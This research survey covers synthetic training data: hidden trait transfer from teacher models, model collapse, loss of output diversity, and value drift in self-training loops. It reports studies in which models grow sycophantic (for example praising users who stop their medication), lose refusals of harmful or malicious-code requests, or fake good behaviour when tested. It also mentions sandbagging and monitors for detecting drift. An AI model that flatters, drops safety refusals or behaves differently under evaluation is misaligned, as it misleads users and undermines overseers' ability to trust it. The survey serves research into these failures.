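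*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find and suppress a trait without knowing beforehand what it is. One teacher writes data for several different tasks, a separate copy of the student is fine-tuned on each set, and the changes in the copies' weights are compared. A trait should change the weights in much the same way each time, while the changes from skills vary with the task. The method in effect divides the average change in each direction by its variance. For example, a skill that contributes 2, 6 and 10 in three copies scores about 0.6, while a trait that contributes 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 scores 150, although its changes are much smaller. Amplifying the high-scoring direction makes the model bring up the trait in unrelated conversations, where a person can recognise it. Removing that direction suppresses the trait with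 almost no loss of skill.

So far this method has worked on animal preferences in one fairly small model. It can miss a trait that passes through some data sets and not others. Egan and colleagues regard that as mostly harmless because student models wouldn't inherit such a trait reliably, but a developer who trained on a data set that does transmit the trait could still end up with a model that has it.

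Filtering also assumes that an example is either harmful or harmless by itself. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that the same examples can have little effect in one training set and do harm in another.

### Examining the teacher

Since reading the data isn't enough, developers have to know which model wrote it and what traits that model has. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data came from and testing the teacher directly for unwanted traits. Anthropic took this kind of precaution when it decided not to use Claude Opus 4 as the teacher for its advice conversations.

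Tests of the teacher can also miss problems. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with about equally strong preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how each teacher's training documents expressed the preference. They conclude that developers need to examine the teacher's training data as well as its behaviour. Cloud and colleagues worry most about a teacher that fakes good behaviour when it suspects a test, and they call for evaluations that examine more than a model's behaviour.

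It makes sense to test the student too, under the instructions it will have in use and not only with direct questions. Many students trained by Feng and colleagues answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers.

Using a teacher from an unrelated model family would probably prevent most of the trait transfer that can't be detected by reading the data. But for a leading laboratory, that usually means relying on a competitor's model, whose training it can't inspect.

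## Does repeated training on model output erase rare views and styles?

A model trained on another model's output may not learn the views and styles that the other model rarely produces, because the data contains few examples of them. Over many rounds of such training, rare content disappears if each round's output replaces all earlier data. Keeping the original data prevents most of the damage in the cases researchers have tested. For a chat model's style and opinions, though, the ordinary training that follows pretraining is probably the bigger threat, because a single pass can remove more than half of the variety in the model's answers.

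### Errors that build up

The *Nature* paper *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made model collapse widely known. A model loses rare content in early collapse, and by late collapse its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

The paper names three sources of error. The main one is statistical, because every training set is finite. If one writer in 10,000 holds an opinion, a sample of 1,000 texts has a 90% chance of missing it, and a model trained on that sample can't pass the opinion on. The second arises when a model is too simple for its data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to two separate clusters puts much of its probability in the gap between them. The third comes from the training procedure, which can distort the result even with unlimited data and a large enough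 model. These errors accumulate over generations because each model learns from the previous one's output and adds new errors.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34, which means the fine-tuned model was about as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. They then cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block, and trained the next generation of the model on the continuations.

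When later generations trained on no original text, performance got worse by what the paper calls "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of between 20 and 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the decline was minor. In one example, given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Most of the text became more predictable over the generations, while a small part became so strange that the first model would never have produced it.

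The set-up probably exaggerates the narrowing because the researchers generated text with beam search. This method looks for the most probable continuation, so it discards unusual wording before any training takes place.

### The simplest case

Statistical error is enough to cause collapse by itself. Suppose we draw n numbers from a normal distribution, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw n numbers from the fit, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. That mean sits slightly closer to the sample than the true mean does, so the estimate is too small by a factor of (1 − 1/n) on average. After k rounds,

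expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^k × original variance

With n = 100, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the estimate and keeps the expected variance constant. But Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the variance still shrinks to zero in practically every run. Both can be true because a few runs with enormous values keep the average constant. For example, if a number either halves or grows by half each round, with equal chances, its average across runs never changes, yet one round of each leaves only 75% of it. When n = 100, the median run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 rounds with the corrected estimate and about 13% with the uncorrected one.

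The number of rounds before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, n. Suresh and colleagues also showed that if each round copies the word frequencies from a fresh sample, a word that occurs m times in the original data survives k rounds with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−m/k).

| Occurrences in the original data | Chance of surviving 10 rounds | Chance of surviving 100 rounds |
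|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 10% | at least 1% |
| 10 | at least 63% | at least 10% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | at least 63% |

The table gives a fair idea of why common content can seem intact for a long time while rare content is disappearing. It is an imperfect guide to opinions, because opinions aren't words and a language model can often reconstruct something it has rarely seen.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

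The loops above discard all earlier data after each round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if the data accumulate instead. Its proof concerns linear regression, which predicts a number y from d inputs. The true relation is linear, with random noise of variance σ². The T sets of inputs come from a standard normal distribution, and T is at least d + 2. Each round reuses these inputs, takes new values of y from the latest model, and adds fresh noise of the same variance.

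Under these assumptions, an earlier proof by Dohmatob and colleagues gives the expected error of the nth model when each round replaces the last:

error = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

If the data accumulate, it is

error = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, because new noise in round i affects only a fraction 1/i of the training set, which becomes 1/i² when the error is squared.

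The researchers also considered a middle case, in which each training set is as large as the accumulated one but consists entirely of the latest model's output. The terms are then 1/i, and their sum grows slowly but without limit. With 10 inputs, 111 examples per round and σ² = 1, the errors are as follows.

| Model | Data replaced | Data replaced by ever larger sets | Data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
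| 1st | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10th | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 100th | 10.00 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

Larger training sets account for most of the improvement in the table, but if they grow only at this rate and the old data is discarded, the error still rises without limit. Keeping the old data holds the error below about 0.165. By the 100th model, the original examples make up just 1% of the accumulated data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) shows that larger sets can be enough by themselves if they grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds, and they must grow faster still if the estimates are biased. Doubling the set every round would work in theory, but after 20 rounds it would be about a million times its original size.

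Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in language models of up to 125 million parameters, trained from scratch on simple children's stories. The models got worse when each round's generated stories replaced the earlier ones, but not when they were added to them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment tests whether a starting data set is preserved, not whether human writing is. With pictures of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but the model no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories. A low average error therefore doesn't rule out the loss of rarer details.

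### What counts as collapse

For *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) read 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, ranging from any increase in error to the loss of nearly all variety. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that accumulating data avoids collapse.

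Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming results depend on discarding all earlier data, which developers don't do in practice. Using a simple model of word frequencies, they estimate that developers could train trillions of models on today's quantity of text before noticing the onset of total collapse. They expect some rare content to disappear, but don't know how much or how fast. Two of them also worked on the accumulation paper, so they aren't neutral, but their point about discarded data seems right for pretraining.

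*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that a model can stop improving as its training set grows if as little as 0.1% of that set is generated data. This is compatible with the accumulation result, because a model can stop benefiting from extra data without getting worse from one generation to the next.

Newer theory has made the picture less tidy:

- *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) constructs cases in which a method that works well on real data collapses quickly on generated data, even though the data accumulate. The bound for linear regression is therefore not a general law.
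- *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) finds that estimates only get worse over the rounds unless some fresh real data arrive. The table above fits this, since the error with accumulated data does rise, just not by much.
- *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) gives a condition for normal distributions on how the generated share of each new batch may change without causing collapse.

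The defence of pretraining applies only partly to alignment data. Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than the internet, often contain no human answers, and can be replaced entirely when a better teacher model becomes available. However, each new chat model normally starts from a model pretrained on a great deal of human text.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested roughly this combination over ten generations with two models of about 7 billion parameters. Each generation wrote 50,000 passages, and the next was a fresh copy of the pretrained model fine-tuned on them. Rarer forms disappeared before common ones. The researchers also scored how consistently the passages used similar sentence structures for similar meanings. Without filtering, this score rose to 0.47 in the first three generations and fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so a developer who stopped checking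 it after the third would have seen only improvement. Starting from a pretrained model each time evidently didn't prevent the decline, although these models date from 2023 and the passages weren't chat answers.

### What a verifier has to know

Guo and colleagues also tried keeping only 70% of the passages in each round. They sustained the score by keeping the 70% that a larger model judged best on tasks such as answering questions from the passage, but not by keeping a random 70%. Selection can add information that the writing model couldn't supply by itself.

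Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good such a verifier has to be. In their theorem, a generator labels examples as belonging to one of two classes and is wrong with probability p. The verifier keeps a correctly labelled example with probability φ and a wrongly labelled one with probability ψ. A simple classifier trained on unlimited surviving data gets everything right if p is below

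p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and everything wrong if p is above it. At that point, wrong labels begin to outnumber right ones among the survivors. Suppose a verifier keeps 90% of the right labels and 30% of the wrong ones, so that p* is 0.75. If the generator is wrong 60% of the time, the survivors are 36 right labels and 18 wrong ones for every 100 generated, and training still works. Without a verifier, φ and ψ are equal, and the generator has to be right more than half the time.

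An imperfect verifier can still help if it keeps right answers more often than wrong ones, by a wide enough margin for that particular generator. In one experiment, a small model calculated a property of matrices correctly 20% of the time. Its 50 best candidates included a correct answer for 60% of problems, but the candidate it assigned the highest probability was correct for only 19%. Training on 10 million unfiltered answers produced a worse model than the generator, while training on answers selected by a perfect verifier produced one nearly twice as accurate as the generator. A verifier that passed about half of the wrong answers still produced some improvement.

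A model that writes better summaries isn't necessarily better at selecting them. Llama 3 wrote better news summaries than Llama 2, but using it to select among Llama 2's summaries worked about as well as choosing at random. Selection by Llama 2 itself worked better. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 tended to select examples that were easy to learn from. The generated set also covered more articles than Llama 2 had originally trained on.

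Over many rounds, the verifier's own errors matter more. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied a verifier that accepts any example close enough to its own estimate of the truth. Filtering improves the model at first by removing noise, but in the long run the model converges on the verifier's estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. Making the verifier stricter changes how fast the model converges but not what it converges on.

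Filtering model output preserves whatever the filter selects for, which seldom includes variety. This is a serious limitation for rare views. In mathematics, a filter can keep a correct but unusual solution because the answer can be checked. On a question such as assisted dying, an AI judge that prefers the standard answer will remove the others as if they were mistakes.

### Narrowing in a single pass

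Output can also become less diverse without repeated training on model output. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model OLMo 3 through post-training. They had each version answer every prompt 16 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The reasoning version learned from about 2.3 million examples written by two teacher models. The general chat version started from the fine-tuned reasoning model and trained on examples from a wider range of sources. The table shows the change at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

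| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| General chat | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

On a set of prompts about contested topics, the reasoning version lost 78%. For stories, the 16 answers went from the equivalent of about seven distinct ones to fewer than three. An AI judge still preferred the new stories more than 97% of the time. Vocabulary became more varied as the meanings converged, so counting different words and phrases would have shown no loss of variety.

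Some of this loss is desirable, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. The loss also doesn't prove that rare opinions have gone, because sixteen nearly identical answers could each explain several positions fairly. The reasoning version's answers on contested topics still contradicted one another, though the researchers can't tell whether this reflects a range of views or incoherence. The general chat version contradicted itself less, which is better evidence that its opinions had narrowed.

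Preference training can make rare views rarer even when its labels are accurate. Suppose 90% of people prefer view A to view B, and a model expresses A in 90% of its answers and B in 10%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's reward is ln 9 higher than B's. If training multiplies each answer's probability by e^r, where r is its reward, as in the idealised method that Shapira and colleagues analysed with β = 1, the odds of A over B rise from 9:1 to 81:1. View B then appears in only 1.2% of answers, although 10% of people still prefer it.

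Human labels may also push models towards ordinary text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes a finding that annotators favour text that a pretrained model considers likely, even among answers matched for correctness. Collecting more labels won't remove this preference. According to *Narrative Flattening* (2026), other researchers traced the names, settings and professions that recur in model-written stories to preference data, not pretraining text.

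This narrowing has a different cause from model collapse and is probably easier for developers to reverse. Collapse loses information through repeated sampling, usually by accident. Preference training shifts probability towards answers that somebody rewarded, but the pretrained model still contains the wider range. The two effects can reinforce each other when a narrowed model generates the next model's training data. In the example, a thousand answers from the narrowed model would include about 12 expressing view B instead of 100. If we treat the view like a word in the earlier table, its minimum chance of surviving ten rounds falls from over 99.9% to about 70%. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) raises the possibility of a wider loop, since people who write with these models also produce more similar text.

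### Restoring the range

Mixing human text into the training data is the best-supported remedy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls it the standard one, and in the *Nature* experiment, 10% human text prevented most of the damage. These results concern prediction error, however, and nobody has shown that 10% also preserves rare opinions. Original writing by people who hold a rare view can restore it, but having people choose between two model-written answers can't if neither answer expresses that view. Their preference for familiar text may even make rare views and styles rarer.

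Using several teachers helps at first. The general chat version of OLMo 3 started from the narrowed reasoning model and regained a median of 40% of the lost diversity during fine-tuning on its broader data. Retraining a narrowed model may account for part of this gain. Preference training then removed so much diversity that the chat version ended up slightly less diverse than the version with two teachers. Using teachers from different companies may also add less variety than expected, because capable models increasingly make the same mistakes.

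The easiest way to try to preserve variety is to sample more randomly. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues generated text at a low temperature, which favours probable words, the models trained on replaced data got worse faster. So it makes sense to avoid low temperatures when generating training data. But Karouzos and colleagues cite evidence that a higher temperature can't recover diversity that training has already removed. They also tried switching off the reasoning model's written reasoning, which made it less accurate without making its answers more varied.

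Specifying the variety in advance is probably more effective. Anthropic's document pipeline assigns thousands of subtypes of text, so the model's habits don't determine how often each one appears. Developers can do the same with positions on a disputed question. *Narrative Flattening* describes another proposal, which is to build preference pairs that favour rare but good answers. This requires a judge that can recognise a good unusual answer, but AI judges tend to give higher ratings to text that is predictable to them.

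Most filters also evaluate each answer separately, as the theorem by Feng and colleagues assumes, so they can't detect that a position has vanished from the data set. Counting the positions before each round of training would reveal this, but only if someone has listed which ones should be there.

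## Do a model's values drift when it trains on its own output?

A model's values can drift, or change unintentionally, when it trains on its own output. Loss of variety is one way this happens, but a training loop could also preserve a wide range of views and still make the model slightly more flattering, or slightly less inclined to refuse harmful requests, in every round. A model that only imitates its own answers usually keeps its traits or gradually loses them. The large shifts have mostly come from loops in which each round pushes the model further than the last.

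### Four kinds of loop

In a self-training loop, a model produces data, a model trains on it, and the trained model produces the next batch. Self-training loops differ in what the model learns from its own output.

The simplest method is imitation, in which the model trains on its own answers as they are. In a common variation, it writes several answers to each prompt and imitates only the best. According to *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), the developers of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models have all used this kind of selection.

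A model can also judge its own answers. Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models in 2024, in which one model writes answers, scores them and trains on the preferences those scores imply. The Google test, in which a chat model improved by training on its own scores, was similar but covered a single round.

In self-play, a model sets itself tasks and tries to solve them. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 method, the model invents coding problems and tries to solve them. Running the code provides an external check on whether the solutions work, but it doesn't measure anything else about the model.

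Self-distillation teaches a model to answer as it would if it had some extra context, such as an instruction or a user's feedback. The model with the context is the teacher, and the same model without it is the student. For a prompt x, extra context f and an answer y that the teacher has written, the loss is

loss = Σₜ KL( P(next token | x, f, y up to t) ‖ P(next token | x, y up to t) )

The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they match. Suppose the teacher begins its answer with "Sorry" 80% of the time and the student 90% of the time. If all other openings are grouped together, the first term of the loss is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.04. Each update adjusts the student to reduce this divergence while keeping the teacher's probabilities fixed. In another version, the student writes the answer and the two distributions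 swap places in the formula. Self-distillation becomes a loop when the updated student serves as the next teacher.

### What selection does in one round

Africa and Mani proved that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to show it, and that this increase grows with the number of candidates. Selection makes the fault rarer if higher-scoring answers are less likely to show it.

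Suppose a model flatters the user in 30% of its answers and writes three answers to each prompt. A judge that always prefers flattery will select a flattering answer 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of the time, while a judge that always prefers candour will select one 0.3³ = 3% of the time. If a new model learned to flatter at the 66% rate, the first judge would select a flattering answer 96% of the time in the next round.

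Africa and Mani trained faults into open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, producing 108 faulty models. They applied seven methods that make a model agree with itself, including self-rewarding and self-revision. The methods usually reduced cheating on tasks and the broad misconduct that can follow from narrow harmful training. Two of them reduced cheating in 80% of runs. But every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it. Sycophancy fell in only 12–42% of runs, depending on the method.

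Their explanation is that some faults are brittle, appearing in one sample and not in the next, so pressure towards agreement between samples removes them. A consistent habit of agreeing with the user survives that pressure and may grow. Selecting the best answer wasn't the main cause of the improvements, since much of the reduction in brittle faults also appeared when the models trained on their own answers without selection. The sycophancy test was also narrow, because it only measured whether models would confirm a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

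### Copying a trait for twenty rounds

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens over many rounds of such training. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The researchers gave each model one of seven traits: sycophancy, hopelessness, contempt for humanity, a superstitious belief in luck, a mystical and effusive tone, reckless financial advice, or pessimism about Nvidia's shares. They then trained each generation on the previous one's output, through imitation of chat answers, imitation of documents, or DPO.

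GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each model's answers to 12 everyday questions showed the trait, on a scale from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the first trained model's score.

In the imitation experiments, each round normally restarted from the original weights, so a trait could pass to the next round only through the generated text. Of 270 runs with documents, 12 amplified a trait. Amplification was also rare with chat answers, and it was sensitive to small changes. Belief in luck grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples but almost vanished when it had learned from 26. With larger datasets, a trait could persist for at least 20 rounds without getting stronger.

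Chance probably accounts for some of the amplification. If 40% of a model's answers show a trait, the share in a sample of 30 will typically be off by about 9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points in a sample of 1,000. A new model trained on a small sample with too many such answers starts with more of the trait. But chance isn't the whole explanation, because when Roe and colleagues repeated the rounds from the same models that expressed hopelessness, using new random numbers, hopelessness grew in 20 of 30 runs. When they also retrained the first model, amplification returned in only one of 170 runs across all the traits they retested.

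Amplification often made the model useless. A model with a strong belief in luck ended up answering almost entirely in emojis, and one with extreme hopelessness apologized endlessly. A developer would notice these failures, but sycophancy was more worrying because the answers stayed fluent. Models in the amplified runs praised users who planned to stop taking their medication or to replace surgery with essential oils.

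These experiments used small add-ons to the model's weights, small datasets and an inexpensive AI judge. They are good evidence that imitation doesn't automatically make traits keep getting stronger, but weaker evidence about training loops with millions of examples.

### Preference training that keeps going

With DPO, by contrast, traits reliably grew stronger across a wide range of settings when each round continued from the previous round's weights. In each round, Roe and colleagues labelled the latest model's answers as better and the original model's as worse, as if users always preferred the newest version. The mystical tone became much stronger and contempt for humanity moderately so, while reckless financial advice barely increased. The AI judge still rated most answers as coherent, although the sentences became very short.

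When every round restarted from the original weights, the growth occurred in only one configuration, with a large dataset and a constant learning rate, and it stopped after the second round.

Restarting each round of training from the original model can keep a trait from compounding. Suppose a trait appears in 5% of answers and each round triples its odds. If the weights carry over, the trait appears in 14% of answers after one round, 32% after two, 59% after three and 81% after four. If every round starts from the original model, the odds triple only once, and the share stays at 14%. In real training the effect varies from round to round, but it can still compound.

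This seems to conflict with evidence that preference training has little effect on values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked four models through one pass of supervised fine-tuning and then preference training. The models answered 550 questions on 11 contested topics, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Supervised fine-tuning set most of the model's values, often very early. After training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, a small Llama model was 38 percentage points more likely to take a neutral position on immigration, reaching that level within the first 9% of training. The model-written Alpaca data made the same model 15 points more likely to express support for immigration. Neither dataset was meant to teach a view on the subject.

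Preference training on two popular datasets usually changed these positions much less, although one algorithm raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues found that the two answers in a pair tended to differ in style and length but take similar positions, so they generated 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Training on these pairs with DPO greatly strengthened a position that the model's answers already favoured, and moved its answers part of the way towards one they didn't.

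So preference training can change a model's values if the preferred answers consistently express different values from the rejected ones. The loop Roe and colleagues built guarantees this difference, because one answer in each pair comes from a model with the trait and the other from a model without it. Ordinary preference data would often lack this difference, but a developer whose users reliably reward flattery would accidentally supply the same kind of pair.

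### From refusing to complying

The largest drift so far appeared in self-distillation. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained two open models, Qwen3 14B and Microsoft's Phi-4 14B, each on its own safe answers to a few harmful requests, with a harmless piece of text as the extra context. After each update, the new model became the teacher.

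On a separate set of 440 harmful requests, compliance rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4. When the student, rather than the teacher, wrote the training answers, compliance reached only 47–57% with the same extra text. Math and instruction-following scores didn't fall, so a developer who checked only these abilities would have missed the change. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models lost more of their safety.

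The researchers also replaced the fixed text with messages from a smaller model playing a user. They told it to accept refusals and never press for help. Compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64%. The simulated user praised refusals at first, but in some runs they also told it to praise whatever came later, including harmful answers.

In preliminary trials, specially selected harmless prompts caused misalignment, but randomly chosen ones did not. The main figures are close to a worst case, because the researchers measured each model at the point in training where it was most harmful, which they found using separate test questions. AI judges did the scoring, but the increases are far too large for ordinary judging errors to explain.

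Two control experiments suggest that the drift came from the teacher changing along with the student, not from the safe text itself. Fine-tuning the models on the original teacher's safe answers slightly reduced compliance, and self-distillation from a fixed teacher didn't increase it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the extra context slightly changes the first few words of an answer, and that the loop then multiplies this change. They found that the trained models differed from the originals mostly in those first words, which often determine whether a model refuses. In the example with "Sorry", a fixed teacher uses that opening 80% of the time, so the student would stop at 80%. If each student becomes the next teacher and the context reduces the odds by the same factor each time, the share falls to 64%, then 44%, then 26%.

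The example leaves out that, before training, the extra text made the models about as likely to comply as they were without it, or less likely. Something during training must turn this small initial effect into a strong push towards compliance, and the researchers don't yet know what.

### Self-play and forgotten refusals

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured the safety of four Qwen2.5 models before and after Absolute-Zero training. It used HarmBench and SALAD-Bench, which are collections of harmful requests, and RedCode-Gen, which contains requests for malicious programs.

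| Model | Safe on HarmBench | Safe on SALAD-Bench | Refused on RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
| General, 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| Coding, 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coding, 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

The smaller coding model went from refusing 50 of the 160 requests for malicious programs to refusing one. In a further test, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. Shao and colleagues stress that safety fell even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

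An agent that operates a computer also became less safe after training on a curriculum it set itself. It had refused to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers, but after training it carried out the request. The agent also became better at finishing tasks, which exposed it to risks it had previously avoided by failing. On a suspicious website, the original agent got stuck after clicking the text box, while the trained agent went on to click the dangerous buttons.

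It is less clear that self-play was the cause. Comparing models before and after training can't separate the effect of inventing their own tasks from the effect of any long training on code. Earlier work cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning data can weaken safety training even when a model isn't training on its own output. Most of the models in the table also had little safety before self-play.

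Reinforcement learning with checkable answers doesn't always have this effect. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) found that drift accumulated during supervised fine-tuning on new tasks but stayed comparatively small during reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning included a penalty for moving away from the original model, which may be part of the reason.

### What has to carry over

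Drift may require weights that carry over from round to round, which could explain why the results differ. The experiments with matching controls allow a rough test of this idea. The third column of the table is an interpretation of each method.

| Loop | Weights carry over? | Each push adds to the last? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating documents | No | No | 12 of 270 runs amplified a trait |
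| Imitating documents | Yes | No | No significant amplification |
| DPO towards the latest answers | No | No | Almost no amplification |
| DPO towards the latest answers | Yes | Yes | Reliable amplification |
| Self-distillation, fixed teacher | Yes | No | No rise in compliance |
| Self-distillation, changing teacher | Yes | Yes | Large rise in compliance |

Carrying the weights over from one round of training to the next isn't enough to cause drift. Roe and colleagues trained one model on its own documents without restarting it and found no significant amplification. With chat answers, hopelessness grew in 16 of 30 repeats when the weights carried over and in 20 of 30 when they didn't. The student of a fixed teacher also kept its updated weights from step to step, but it didn't become more compliant.

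When a model imitates its own output, it has already reached its target. If it shows a trait in 40% of its answers, about 40% of its training examples will have the trait, so a perfect copy would stay at 40%. With DPO or a changing teacher, the model can approach its target without ever reaching it, because DPO keeps raising the probability of one kind of answer relative to another, and a changing teacher keeps moving away from its student.

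Drift can also occur without any change to a model's weights. Shao and colleagues had a large coding model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, work on software problems for three rounds and store the lessons as notes, without updating its weights. With the notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%. In a separate simulation, a customer-service agent behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds earned good ratings, and its safety score had fallen sharply by round 60.

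A better explanation is that large, cumulative drift needs both something that carries over, whether weights or notes, and a signal that keeps pushing in the same direction. This is an inference from experiments with different models, traits and tests. It doesn't explain every case, since hopelessness sometimes grew through imitation alone. It also isn't clear why self-play reduced safety. The reward for working code may have consistently pushed the model towards completing every task, or the model may have forgotten behaviour it no longer practised.

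Values can also drift without a loop, as the change in views on immigration shows. A loop matters because a shift too small to notice in one round can grow into a large change over many rounds.

### When users are part of the loop

The training loop can also include people, as in the lock-in hypothesis that Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2025. As Roe and colleagues describe it, a model learns beliefs from its training data and influences the people who talk to it, and those people then write the next model's data. Qiu and colleagues studied the idea by comparing past model versions and simulating the loop.

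Suppose 60% of users hold a certain view and the model expresses it in 70% of its answers. If users move a tenth of the way towards the model, 61% of them will hold the view. If the next model again exaggerates by ten points, it will express the view in 71% of its answers. After ten rounds, 70% of users will hold the view and the model will express it in close to 80% of its answers. The drift in this example depends on the exaggeration, because a model that matched its users exactly would leave the share of users who hold the view at 60%.

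A developer who compared each model with its current users would find the same ten-point gap every time and might conclude that nothing was changing. The developer could detect the drift only by checking users' earlier opinions. Friends, newspapers and other models also influence real users, so any one model probably influences them much less than in the example.

User ratings create a more direct loop. The update that made GPT-4o flatter users included a reward based on those ratings. If a company keeps updating the same weights in response to ratings, its training resembles the DPO loop in which traits grew. Roe and colleagues consider sycophancy the most natural candidate for amplification. They also mention sandbagging, which raters might encourage by rewarding caution.

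### Restarting and anchoring

Restarting from the original weights is the safeguard with the most direct support. But it doesn't remove a trait that the data keeps passing on, including one hidden by subliminal learning. It also loses any skills that accumulate only in the weights, and building up such skills is often the purpose of self-training. Developers who want to keep some gains from earlier rounds can instead limit how many rounds of preference training build on one another, as Roe and colleagues suggest.

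Another option is to keep the weights but penalise distance from the original model. In the experiments with opposing answers, reinforcement learning with such a penalty changed a small Llama model's support for immigration by at most two percentage points, while DPO changed it substantially. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* found that a stronger penalty generally reduced drift during supervised fine-tuning. But the penalty also discourages changes that would have improved the model's values.

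DPO limits how far a model moves from a reference model. In the loop where traits grew, the reference in each round was the model from the previous round, so DPO limited the change per round but not the total change. Using the original model as the reference in every round should limit the total too, although Roe and colleagues didn't test this with weights that carried over between rounds.

### Fixed tests and drift monitors

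Developers can check for drift with prompts and human labels that they collect before the loop starts and never train on. The labels have to stay fixed because an AI judge that is updated with the model, or users who have grown used to the model, may drift too.

Each new model also needs to be compared with the first one. Suppose the smallest model's safety loss of 4.5 percentage points on HarmBench had built up evenly over twenty checks. Each score would be about 0.2 points lower than the last. With 400 test prompts, random variation in a single score is roughly 2.4 points, so comparing neighbouring checks would not reveal the trend. Even the total loss could be partly chance on a test of that size. SALAD-Bench, with over 21,000 prompts, gives much clearer evidence of a decline.

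Tests also need to cover more than chat. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then became misaligned more broadly. Further safety training on chat prompts made it look aligned in chat evaluations, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose an automatic monitor for the gaps between human checks. It compares new answers with the original model's answers on four measures, each normally between 0 and 1, and combines them into one index:

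drift = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

"Distribution" is the change in the overall spread of answers. If the four measures are 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, the index is about 0.38. The process stops if the index exceeds 0.44, an answer breaks all its constraints, the risk of losing earlier gains becomes too high, or quality no longer improves.

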